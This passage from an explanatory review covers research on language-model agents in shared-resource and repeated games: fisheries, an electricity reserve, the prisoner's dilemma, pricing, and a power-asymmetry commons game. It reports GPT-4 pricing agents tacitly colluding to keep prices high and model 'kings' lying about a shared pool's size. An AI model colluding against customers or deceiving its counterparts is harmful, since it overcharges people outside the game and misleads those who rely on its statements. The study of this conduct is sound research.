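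David Levhari and Leonard Mirman's 1980 paper *The Great Fish War* models a fishery shared by a few users who plan ahead, each taking the others' plans as given. They fish harder than they would under joint management, so the stock settles at a lower level but doesn't vanish. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise other theoretical work, which found that selfish users may waste some of a resource's value without exhausting it, but exhaust it if they are impatient enough.

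The folk theorem, a group of results about repeated games, explains why the threat at the lake can sustain cooperation. Players who care enough about the future can maintain almost any mutually beneficial arrangement, because a player who breaks it stands to lose more later than they gain now. The 5/6 calculation follows the same logic, with a fish stock added. The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, so players may still fail to achieve it.

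So in theory, a collapse could result from either short-sightedness or self-interest. Selfish experts would empty the lake if they knew when the fishing would end. When there is no known end date, moderately patient fishers can preserve the lake if they trust or fear each other enough.

### People who had the fish to themselves

One way to tell misjudgment from rivalry is to have each person manage a resource alone. Erling Moxnes's *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) describes experiments in which human participants each had exclusive rights to a simulated fish stock, so any fish they left in the water remained theirs. They still overused the stock, which Moxnes attributed to misperceptions of how it responds to harvesting.

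A lone owner has no strategic reason to overuse a resource, because there is no neighbour to distrust, nobody to punish and no one else to clean up the damage. Extreme impatience could still explain the overuse, but a simpler explanation is that people are bad at judging how a stock will change over time. Language models learned from what people have written, so if they overharvest, this need not reflect a weakness peculiar to machines.

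We could run the same control on the lake example. A single agent with all 100 tons to itself should take 50 a month at any discount factor above 1/2. If it took 80, we could attribute that to bad arithmetic, poor foresight or a misunderstanding of the task, rather than to competition with other fishers.

### A reserve that selfish optimisers would have kept

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept the rivals in and asked what perfectly calculating selfish agents would have done in the same position. Their agents are four "prosumers", households that both produce and use electricity. Each has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in the daytime and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if it stores the whole surplus in its own battery, it runs 2.75 kWh short each night, or 11 kWh for the group. It can cover the gap by drawing on a shared reserve, switching off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or buying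 expensive electricity from the grid. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full.

The reserve refills like a fish population with limited room. It grows fastest when it is half full, and hardly at all when it is nearly full or nearly empty. The researchers varied only the speed of growth. In the easiest condition, a half-full reserve gains 13.75 kWh a day, more than the 11 kWh the group needs. In the hardest, it gains at most 9.17 kWh a day, so the group needs 20% more than the reserve can replace.

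Even then, saving the reserve would require only a small sacrifice. The group must use 1.83 kWh less each night, so each household would have to give up about 0.46 of its 3 flexible kWh.

Each agent was instructed to keep its own electricity running "for as long as the run lasts". The prompt included a warning that heavy use would lower the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you", but no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. They also didn't know that runs lasted 24 rounds, so backward induction could not justify depleting the reserve here either. Each run used four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3), with ten runs per model in each condition.

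For comparison, the researchers calculated two benchmarks. In one, a planner chooses a single policy to serve all four households. In the other, which they call open access, each household optimises only its own service and expects the rest to do likewise. Both benchmarks use a discount factor. The table shows how far the reserve fell short of half full, as a share of that level and averaged over the run, so that 0 means it never dipped below half and 1 would mean it was always empty:

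| | Group needs exactly the best refill | Needs 10% more | Needs 20% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish optimisers, factor 0.90 | 0.000 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| Selfish optimisers, factor 0.92 | 0.000 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| Selfish optimisers, factor 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
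| Planner, factor 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Even selfish optimisers preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95, but the language models drained it. In the hardest condition, 29 of the 30 groups emptied it almost completely, typically between rounds 14 and 20, and at least 93% of the expensive grid electricity was used in the second half of the run. The agents were hurting themselves, so self-interest alone can't explain the result. Self-interest combined with impatience can explain it, because selfish optimisers with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92 drain the reserve about as badly. Those factors would have been high enough for restraint at the fast-growing lake.

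Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that limited planning, partial understanding of how the reserve renews itself, and failure to coordinate could all produce the same behavior as discounting the future by 8 to 10% a round. They expressly decline to conclude that the models discount at that rate, and some of their results are also evidence against a fixed discount factor.

In one additional condition, the reserve refilled quickly but the households needed more, again 20% above the best refill. The models' shortfalls were between 0.63 and 0.72, compared with 0.19 for selfish optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90. Matching the models' shortfalls would require a factor below 0.90, so the same models would have to be less patient in this version of the task than in the other. Impatience that changes with the refill rate is unlikely to be a preference. More reasoning effort also cut Gemini's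 shortfall from 0.455 to 0.102 in the hardest condition, which suggests that its agents had been misjudging the situation more than discounting the future. GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3 showed no such improvement.

Grok-4.3's behaviour fits an even simpler explanation. Suppose each agent stores all its surplus, uses its own battery first, and requests whatever it still needs that night from the reserve. Four such agents would request 1.11 times the best refill over the first twelve rounds, which matches the average for Grok-4.3's groups. If we ignore wear on the reserve, this rule would leave it with half a kWh at the end of round 14, and Grok-4.3's groups emptied theirs in round 14 on average. An agent following this rule covers each night's need without weighing the present against the future, which does no harm as long as the reserve refills as fast as the agents draw from it.

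The prompt may also have misled the agents. It describes the refill as "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is true when the reserve is more than half full, but below that the inflow shrinks as the reserve empties, and at zero it stops. An agent that believed the description would expect an empty reserve to refill fastest, and might think draining it was fairly safe. It saw the expected inflow for the current round, but its prompt contained no record of earlier rounds, so it couldn't notice the inflow falling. GovSim's agents, by contrast, were given the correct rule. The optimisers in the benchmarks also knew the real refill equation, so comparing the models with them is less fair than it looks.

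The benchmarks also have weaknesses. They consider only policies that contribute, save and withdraw constant fractions, and they count a solution as stable if no household can improve its result by more than about 5%. They assume an endless future, but the runs had 24 rounds. The calculation searches for only one stable outcome, so there may be others in which selfish, patient households drain the reserve because each expects the rest to do so, as at the lake. The agents could not talk to each other to avoid such an outcome. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are also small, cheap versions of their developers' models, so the result may not apply to stronger ones.

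### Fitting values and short-sightedness together

The energy study matches groups to the ideal optimisers they most resemble. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) use a method they call the Preference-Behavior Model to try to estimate an agent's motives and its planning from its individual choices.

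The first half of the method describes what an agent values. It gives weights to the agent's own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and the state of the environment. The other half describes how the agent turns these values into choices. In each round it can pick a whole number from 0 to 10, so it has eleven actions, and the model assigns every action *a* a probability:

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(a) + ω × P_one(a)] + ε/11

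P_full is what an agent would do if it planned to the end of the game, discounting later rounds by a factor δ. P_one is what it would do if it considered only the current round. The planning weight ω is how often the agent uses the one-round view, and the lapse rate ε is how often it ignores values and picks at random. Both planners favour better actions but don't always take the best one, and the precision parameter β sets how strong that preference is. The parameter b allows for a habit of repeating or avoiding the previous choice.

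If an action gives a quick profit but causes trouble later, the full planner might choose it 10% of the time and the one-round planner 70%. If the agent uses the one-round view a quarter of the time and lapses a tenth of the time, the formula gives 0.9 × (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7) + 0.1/11, or about 23%. The fitting procedure works backwards from the agent's actual choices, searching for the values, discount factor, planning weight and other parameters that make those choices most probable.

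This is close to the distinction between patience and foresight. An agent with a low δ considers later rounds in every decision but gives them little weight, while an agent with a high ω often leaves them out entirely. Over many situations, a low δ and a high ω produce somewhat different patterns of choices, and the method relies on that difference.

Abels and colleagues applied it to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, three mid-sized models that they ran on their own computers. Each model played three games against a scripted partner, in 500 different scenarios per game. In one game, players contribute to a common good, and in another, they contribute to avert a possible loss. In the third, a common-pool resource game, players choose how hard to exploit a shared stock of up to 25 units.

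In fifteen separate choice tests, such as dividing money with a stranger or giving some up for an environmental cause, all three models valued another person's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, however, the fitted weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. In the common-pool resource game, the weight on the environment, meaning the state of the stock, was also close to zero. The difference persisted in the last round, when all three models still earned more for themselves than the choice tests had predicted. Short-sightedness can't explain a selfish choice in the last round, because there are no future rounds to misjudge, so at least part of the models' behavior was self-interested.

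The study is much less conclusive about foresight. Abels and colleagues report the fitted motives for each model and game, but not the fitted discount factor or planning weight. They do report that predictions of new choices get worse if they assume an agent that plans to the end, never discounts and almost always picks the best action. But that comparison removes discounting, one-round planning, habit, lapses and imprecision all at once. The full model's advantage might come entirely from allowing for random errors, in which case it would not be evidence of short-sightedness. Removing only the one-round planner, or only the discounting, would test for short-sightedness directly.

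Even with published values, it would be difficult to separate short-sightedness from self-interest. Abels and colleagues note that a small contribution could reflect little concern for others, limited planning or heavy discounting, and that their method doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate motives from decision-making. If two explanations fit the choices equally well, the conclusion depends partly on the researchers' starting assumptions, which favour full planning and little discounting unless the choices indicate otherwise.

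One of their experiments comes close to holding motives fixed. They instructed models to care only about the environment, then checked whether the fitted environmental weight came out at 1. It averaged 0.985 in the game about averting a loss and 0.879 in the game about a common good, but only 0.423 in the common-pool resource game. With the same instructions, the agents protected the shared stock much less consistently than they protected the environment in the other games. They may have failed to work out what harms the stock. Another possible explanation is that in some scenarios the stock refills to its limit even after a moderate harvest. An agent devoted to the environment can then harvest some of it without depleting it, and the fitting procedure may wrongly attribute this to an interest in money.

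The common-pool game also requires less foresight from an agent than the lake does. The prompt includes the partner's rule, so the agent doesn't have to guess how the partner will respond. The stock grows by a fixed amount each round, so leaving more of it doesn't produce more growth, whereas leaving more fish would. In one of the game's two versions, earnings don't depend on the stock and a player who destroys it keeps earning as before, so a selfish agent with perfect foresight has no financial reason to preserve it.

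The games also last only one to five rounds, and the agent knows how many. Five rounds would be too few to show the slow collapse at the lake, where a group one ton over the threshold doesn't run out of fish until the sixth month.

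## Do language models take the future into account in repeated games?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma tests only one part of foresight, predicting how others will react, because it has no shared stock to deplete. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing.

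Defecting earns more in a single round whatever the other player does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But in a longer match, defecting can lose the defector points in later rounds if the other player would otherwise have kept cooperating.

### What a player has to predict

Suppose that the match continues after each round with probability δ, which plays the same role as the discount factor at the lake. Suppose also that the opponent uses a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average. Defecting throughout earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which comes to 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if δ ≥ 1/2:

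| Chance that the match ends after a round | Average length | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 rounds | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 4 rounds | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 1.3 rounds | 4 | 5.3 |

The best strategy depends on the opponent. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, so cooperating with it is best in the two longer matches. An opponent who always cooperates never retaliates, so defecting earns 5 points a round instead of 3. Defecting is also better against an opponent who chooses at random, earning an average of 3 points a round compared with 1.5 for cooperating.

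A player therefore has to estimate how long the match will last and whether the opponent's moves depend on its own. That dependence is hard to observe, because grim trigger, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look the same as long as both players cooperate. A player could test for it by defecting once, but a grim-trigger opponent would then defect for the rest of the match.

### GPT-4 and a partner who defected once

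In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 ten-round, two-player games against each other and themselves. The researchers labelled the two options F and J so the labels wouldn't reveal which was cooperative. Each model had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), so it couldn't write out any reasoning first.

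GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by defecting. When a scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never went back to cooperating. Defecting was not short-sighted here. Backward induction, the reasoning that leads selfish fishers with a known end date to empty the lake at once, also leads to defecting in every round of a match of known length. And because this partner cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, every defection earned extra points.

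Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 in advance how its partner would behave, and it defected in all ten rounds. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again in the third round. Cooperating again is sensible when a partner has made one mistake and might retaliate, but this partner was scripted and would never have retaliated, so GPT-4 gave up points. GPT-4's moves depended on what it was told about the other player, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was considering later rounds.

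The difference between predicting and acting is clearer in another game, the "Battle of the Sexes". A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other prefers ballet. They get nothing if they go to different places. People who play this repeatedly often take turns, so Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 didn't adapt to the pattern, even though further checks indicated that it could predict the partner's moves. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the partner's next move before choosing its own.

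GPT-4 could make the forecast but often didn't use it unless the prompt asked for it first. This may be because GPT-4 had to answer in a single token, so it could write down a prediction only when asked for one. Reasoning models can write out predictions unprompted before they answer, so GPT-4's failure in 2023 is little evidence of how they would behave.

### When the match is likely to end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether models respond to how long a match is likely to last by running tournaments with the three chances of ending in the table above. Most tournaments began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten scripted strategies and two language models. Over five phases, every player played every other, and the strategies that scored better got more copies in the next phase. In each round, the models received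 a prompt with the payoffs, the chance of ending, the history of the match and an instruction to maximise their total score.

The share of moves on which each model cooperated was as follows:

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

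Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its behaviour when a high chance of the game ending made defection the better choice. At a 75% chance, it defected almost every time, and by the last phase 16 of the 24 players were copies of it. GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more than before and was extinct by the third phase. It gave too much weight to the future, giving up points now for later rounds that would probably never be played.

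The smaller drop at 25% is harder to interpret. Cooperation is still the best reply to tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so a model that cooperates less may be overreacting to the risk of the match ending. It may also have met more opponents who defected, because the mix of players differed between tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so they couldn't measure how much of the difference was due to chance.

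The models also wrote a short explanation before every move, nearly 32,000 in total. Two other language models classified a tenth of these by whether they mentioned the length of the match and whether they discussed what kind of opponent they faced. About three-quarters of the explanations from each company's models discussed the opponent. Gemini mentioned the length of the match more often than OpenAI's models did. Payne and Alloui-Cros report rates of 94% and 76%, but their counts for the separate conditions add up to only about 70% and 58%. In the tournament with a 75% chance of ending, Gemini mentioned the length in 146 of 148 sampled explanations.

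Models sometimes mention the future but reason about it incorrectly. In one explanation, GPT-4o-mini noted the 75% chance that the match would end, yet chose to cooperate because this could build trust. A Gemini model made the opposite mistake in a match with a 25% chance of ending after each round. It defected against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat because, it wrote, "I should prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". If two players are stuck defecting and one plays strict tit-for-tat, the other can cooperate, score nothing for one round, and restore mutual cooperation. At those odds, this earns 9 points on average, while defecting to the end earns 4.

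In the only sampled case where Gemini mentioned the 75% chance of the match ending after each round and still cooperated, it had calculated that the match would last four rounds on average. The correct average is 1.3 rounds; a 75% chance of continuing would give four. Cooperating would have been reasonable in a four-round match, so the move was consistent with the mistaken forecast. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such cases as evidence that the written reasoning produces the move rather than just justifying it. That is plausible, but the same earlier misreading could also produce both the reasoning and the move.

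### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini's failure to adjust to the length of the match now looks like a feature of an older generation of models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, along with the older GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B. Each model played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and was told to maximise its own points. In one-round games, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas.

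In the repeated version, the chance of another round was 80%, and players could see the last three rounds. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the average across all pairings and games rose from 0.07 without repetition to 0.59 with it. The models' written reasons often mentioned trust or their influence on the other player's next move. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which more successful models gradually replaced the others, the average reached 0.99, so in these games selfish players also gained by cooperating with the right partners.

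Tewolde and colleagues also tried 70% and 90% chances of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation changed little. With the payoffs in this study, cooperation is the best reply to grim trigger whenever the chance is at least 50%, so a player who calculated correctly would cooperate in all three versions. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models ignore the chance of another round. Chances of 30% or 40% would have been a better test.

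The results were less encouraging when players met a different partner each round. Each new partner could see a player's record, so a player who defected could lose the cooperation of later partners. To foresee this, a model has to predict how strangers, rather than one familiar opponent, will react to its past behavior. The average payoff was only 0.32, and it fell to 0.23 when players could also see whom their partner had met before and how those players had behaved. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also tended to cooperate more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what we would expect from an agent that cooperates for the sake of future payoffs.

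### Sellers who avoid price wars

Two competing sellers face a similar dilemma. If both charge a high price, both do well, but each could win customers by undercutting the other. The undercut seller may respond by cutting its own price, and a price war can leave both worse off. Sellers who expect this may keep prices high without agreeing to do so, which economists call tacit collusion.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a simulated market for 300 periods. In each period, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate. Their prompt included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, but it did not suggest collusion or retaliation, explain how demand worked, or mention that the competitor was a computer program. Each agent also wrote down plans and insights,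 which the software included in that agent's next prompt. In a separate test with a single seller, GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with such notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the software erased them.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the primary goal, and the other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both led to prices above the competitive level, the level at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its price alone. The profit-focused prompt led to higher prices, and profits came close to what one owner of both firms could earn. In some runs, prices even exceeded what that owner would charge, so the sellers were giving up profit.

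In later experiments, the researchers told sellers to prefer earlier profits, and they repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025:

| | Average price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting mentioned | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, also told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit-focused prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
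| One owner of both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

High prices alone don't prove that the agents foresaw anything. Fish and colleagues based their market on a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, in which simple programs that had no language and wrote no plans also reached high prices after long periods of trial and error.

Fish and colleagues found that 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to early points in the completed runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the gap between cost and the price a monopolist would charge. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount.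 Erasing the agent's notes can't explain both a rise and a fall, so the agents must have been responding to what the sentences said. This is much stronger evidence that the agents' written reasoning influenced their prices than a match between explanations and moves would be, though sentences about price wars were rare and the effect was small.

This evidence also does not show that the agents judged the danger of a price war correctly. A seller with the profit-focused prompt lowered its price by only about 0.01 in the period after its competitor cut its price by 0.10. When Fish and colleagues paired this kind of seller with one whose prompt mentioned undercutting, the second seller charged less and earned more. The threatened price war was evidently too mild to make undercutting unprofitable. An agent that overestimates retaliation will keep its prices high, just as one that predicts it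 accurately might.

If the agents were weighing the future, telling them to prefer earlier profits should have made undercutting more attractive. Prices barely changed, but this doesn't show that the agents ignored the future. The prompt didn't specify how much less later profit was worth, and a seller who discounts the future only slightly has little reason to charge less. The plans written under this prompt were also 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, so the instruction may have drawn more attention to the future.

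Customers lose out when sellers cooperate in this way. Under the study's demand formula, they would buy about 94 units per period at the competitive price and 73 at the monopoly price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models divided several product markets among themselves without communicating directly. Restraint at the lake preserves the fish for everyone who depends on them, but in a market the same ability to anticipate retaliation can help sellers overcharge customers, who have no part in the game. These sellers would therefore score well on a test that counts cooperation between agents as success.

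### Might the models be repeating what they have read?

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of the most widely discussed games in social science. Tit-for-tat became famous after it did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, and the models' training data presumably includes a great deal about it. A model could therefore cooperate, retaliate and forgive sensibly by following standard advice, without predicting anything about the current match. When Gemini miscalculated the length of the match, it also justified cooperating by naming tit-for-tat and citing its past effectiveness.

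Payne and Alloui-Cros argue against this explanation. Their models faced unfamiliar opponents, including other language models and players who chose partly at random, and could not know when a match would end. The models also played in different styles, although they had presumably read the same literature. But tit-for-tat was designed to work without knowing who the opponent is, and two models can learn different strategies from the same texts. Gemini's switch to defection is better evidence against the explanation, because Gemini was responding to a number in the prompt. However, "cooperate in long games and defect in short ones" is also a textbook rule. A model can apply it by judging whether 75% is a high chance of ending, without working out what either choice would earn.

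Changes in wording don't rule out recall either. Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, and GPT-4 remained just as unforgiving. So its behaviour didn't depend on particular words, but it could still have recognised the familiar pattern of payoffs.

The less familiar games in the study by Tewolde and colleagues give the objection some support. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount from $2 to $5. If the amounts differ, both receive the lower one, with a $2 bonus for the player who named it and a $2 penalty for the other. Their combined payoff is highest when both name $5, but each can then gain by naming slightly less. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often undercut the other player in the first round, even though the game would probably continue. The models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde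 and colleagues suspect the reason is that the game is simple or that it appears often in training text. These explanations are hard to separate because the traveler's dilemma, with four options per player, is also harder to reason about.

The pricing experiments look less like a textbook exercise, because the agents had to learn how customers responded. But business writing contains many warnings about price wars, and Fish and colleagues leave open what in GPT-4's training made it avoid them. They also point out that published antitrust cases, and even papers like their own, may teach models how sellers keep prices high.

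A small change to the payoffs would better distinguish calculation from recall. Suppose the match has a 25% chance of ending after each round, but both players now get 2.5 points instead of 1 when they both defect. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and the match is just as long on average. Against grim trigger or tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout still earns 12 points on average, but defecting throughout now earns 12.5 instead of 8. A model that works out the consequences should switch to defecting, while a model that has only learned to cooperate in long matches would keep cooperating.

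## Do models that reason more preserve shared resources better?

If agents empty the lake only because they can't foresee the effects of their catches, models that reason better should preserve it more often. Some evidence fits this. A small model trained on a reasoning model's output preserved the lake where much larger conventional models had failed, and extra reasoning effort cut Gemini's depletion of the shared electricity reserve by more than three quarters. But an agent that reasons better may also conclude that its neighbours are about to take everything, and so have a reason to take the fish first.

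Three studies put newer models in games of this kind. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested eleven models, first as equals and then with one agent holding more power. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, went back to GovSim but removed the group chat. For *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write strategies for groups of up to 256 players. We can't rank the models across these studies, because the games differ in how hard it is to cooperate and the studies measure different things:

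| Study | Players | Can they talk? | What an unharvested unit earns | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | 5 | After each catch | Nothing until someone takes it | Share of runs that last 12 months |
| Borah | 4 | No | A quarter of its value to each player, every month | Share of runs that last 12 months |
| Yuan and colleagues | 5 | No | Nothing until someone takes it | Share of the 12 months survived |
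| Willis and colleagues | 4 to 256 | No | Nothing until someone takes it | Total earnings |

### A pool that selfish agents would preserve

In Borah's game, four copies of a model share a pool of up to $120. Each month, each agent takes up to $30 in multiples of $3, and whatever remains doubles, up to the $120 limit. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. The group can therefore take $60 a month from a full pool, or $15 each, and the pool will refill every time. The agents know the game lasts 12 months.

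The table shows the percentage of the five runs for each model and setting that lasted the full 12 months. A boss or king moves after the other three agents and sees what they took. The boss can take at most $30, like everyone else, but the king can take everything that is left. In the last column, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand and may lie about it.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
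|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

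Among equals, ten of the eleven models preserved the pool in every run. The exception was o4-mini, a reasoning model. This game must be easier than GovSim's, because GPT-4o-mini, which emptied GovSim's lake in the first month of every run, also has a perfect score here. The perfect scores therefore don't show that the newer models can preserve GovSim's lake.

The payoffs explain why. Each month, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves, so taking a dollar earns it 1/3 and leaving the dollar earns it 1/4 at once. As long as the pool is short of the $60 it needs to refill, a dollar left also becomes two dollars next month. Even if the four agents then empty the pool, each gets half a dollar more, worth another 1/6. Leaving the dollar therefore earns 5/12 in total, more than the 1/3 from taking it, so a selfish agent should hold back even if it expects everyone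 to empty the pool next month. At the lake, by contrast, an agent that leaves a ton for greedy neighbours gets back only 0.4 tons.

A selfish agent gains by taking more only in the last month, and the models seem to have acted accordingly. With Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash, the group earned exactly $920 in every run. Four agents earn that amount if they each take $15 a month for eleven months, which earns the group $80 a month, and then $30 each in the twelfth, which earns it $40. Selfish agents with good foresight would do this. The group could have earned $1,440 by never taking anything.

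Borah's efficiency score doesn't show this, because it counts only what the agents take. Those three models score a perfect 1.0 and GPT-4o scores 0.81, although GPT-4o's agents earned more as a group, $1,052, by taking less. So the baseline shows that most of these models can work out a sustainable catch and stick to it when doing so is in their interest. It is weak evidence about whether they would cooperate at the lake, where the temptation is much greater.

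The runs are also less independent than they look. Borah set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so five runs of one model can be almost identical.

### One agent with more power

Runs were much less likely to last the full year under a boss or king. Across all eleven models, 52 of 55 runs lasted the full year among equals, compared with 36 under a boss, 15 under a king and 7 under a king who could lie. Borah reports that survival rates fell, relative to each model's own baseline, by an average of 34.5% under a boss, 72.7% under a king and 87.3% under a king who could lie. In a test with two models, replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no meaningful difference, so the agents weren't just acting out a story about kings.

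Most of the damage to the pool comes from the king's freedom to take everything. In a statistical analysis of six of the models, letting the king lie didn't detectably shorten the pool's life, though it did give the king a larger share. The kings lied in 108 of 115 rounds, after a prompt told them that their announcement of the pool's size did not have to be true. Most understated its size, which could even help preserve the pool, because the peasants then take less.

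The two models that Borah classes as reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, preserved the pool less often than the others. Under a boss, they preserved it in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 34 of 45 for the other models. Under a king, they did so in 2 of 10, compared with 13 of 45. The sample is small, and both models are from the same company and date from April 2025. The line between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also unclear, because Borah counts GPT-5 as non-reasoning and every agent had to write out some reasoning before it answered.

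Inability to calculate doesn't explain most of the collapses. Borah gave six of the models 50 questions on each of several skills. All six predicted next month's pool almost perfectly, and they scored between 92% and 96% when choosing between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that earns more over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini also chose a sustainable amount every time in a separate test, but as king it emptied the pool almost immediately.

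The king's written reasoning suggests why. With $78 left after the peasants' turn, it worked out that taking $72 would earn $25.50 that month, and it took that amount. If it had taken $18, it would have earned $21 and the pool would have refilled, so it could have earned about as much again the next month. The king gave up those later earnings for an extra $4.50 that month. The prompts that Borah prints don't mention that a pool below $12 collapses, so the king may have expected the remaining $6 to become $12, but that would still have been a very bad trade. The king made this short-sighted choice even though it could pick the better strategy when asked directly.

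### When better reasoning supplies a reason to grab

The reasoning models failed differently, with many of their peasants taking the maximum because they expected the king to take whatever they left. One o4-mini peasant justified this by backward induction, arguing that because everyone knows when the game ends, everyone will grab as much as possible from the start. Borah treats such arguments as correct for a game played only once, and describes the agents as too pessimistic rather than bad at reasoning.

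But this game lasts 12 months, and the peasant got the backward induction wrong. In month 12, a selfish king takes everything that is left, so the peasants take $30 each and leave $30, which earns everyone $10. If the peasants leave $60 in month 11, the king can take it all, which earns him $20 and ends the game, or leave it, which earns him $15 at once and $10 in month 12. A selfish king who looks one month ahead will leave it. The peasants also gain by leaving the $60, because each then earns over $30 in the two months instead of $10. The king has even more to lose by taking everything in earlier months.

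The o4-mini peasant seems to have applied a famous argument without checking whether it holds for these payoffs. The argument does hold at the lake, because uncaught fish earn nothing. The same problem made it hard to tell calculation from recall in the prisoner's dilemma, but here the textbook argument led the agent to defect.

Peasants who expect a greedy king can also make the collapse inevitable by taking too much themselves. Every o4-mini peasant took more than its fair share in every month it played under a king. If three peasants each take $30 from a pool of $120, only $30 is left, and even a king who takes nothing can't get the pool back above $60. This complicates Borah's conclusion that the most powerful agent decides the outcome. That conclusion relies partly on a strong negative correlation between the share the leader takes and how long the pool lasts, but the two are linked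 by definition, since a leader who takes everything ends the game.

Predicting another agent's greed can also help preserve the pool if there is a limit on how much that agent can take. GPT-5's bosses took close to the $30 maximum every month. Its workers took only about $9 each, which kept the total just under $60, and all five runs lasted the year. The workers earned less than the boss, but more than they would have from a collapsed pool. When the king had no limit, GPT-5's peasants often stopped restraining themselves, and the pool lasted 3.8 months on average.

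GPT-4o, a conventional model from 2024, had the best overall record in runs with a powerful agent. In one run, its king took nothing in the first month, to encourage the peasants to hold back. In the last month, its kings and peasants took much more, explaining that the future no longer mattered. So their earlier restraint depended on the future, but they began by expecting the others to respond well.

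### The same model with different things to think about

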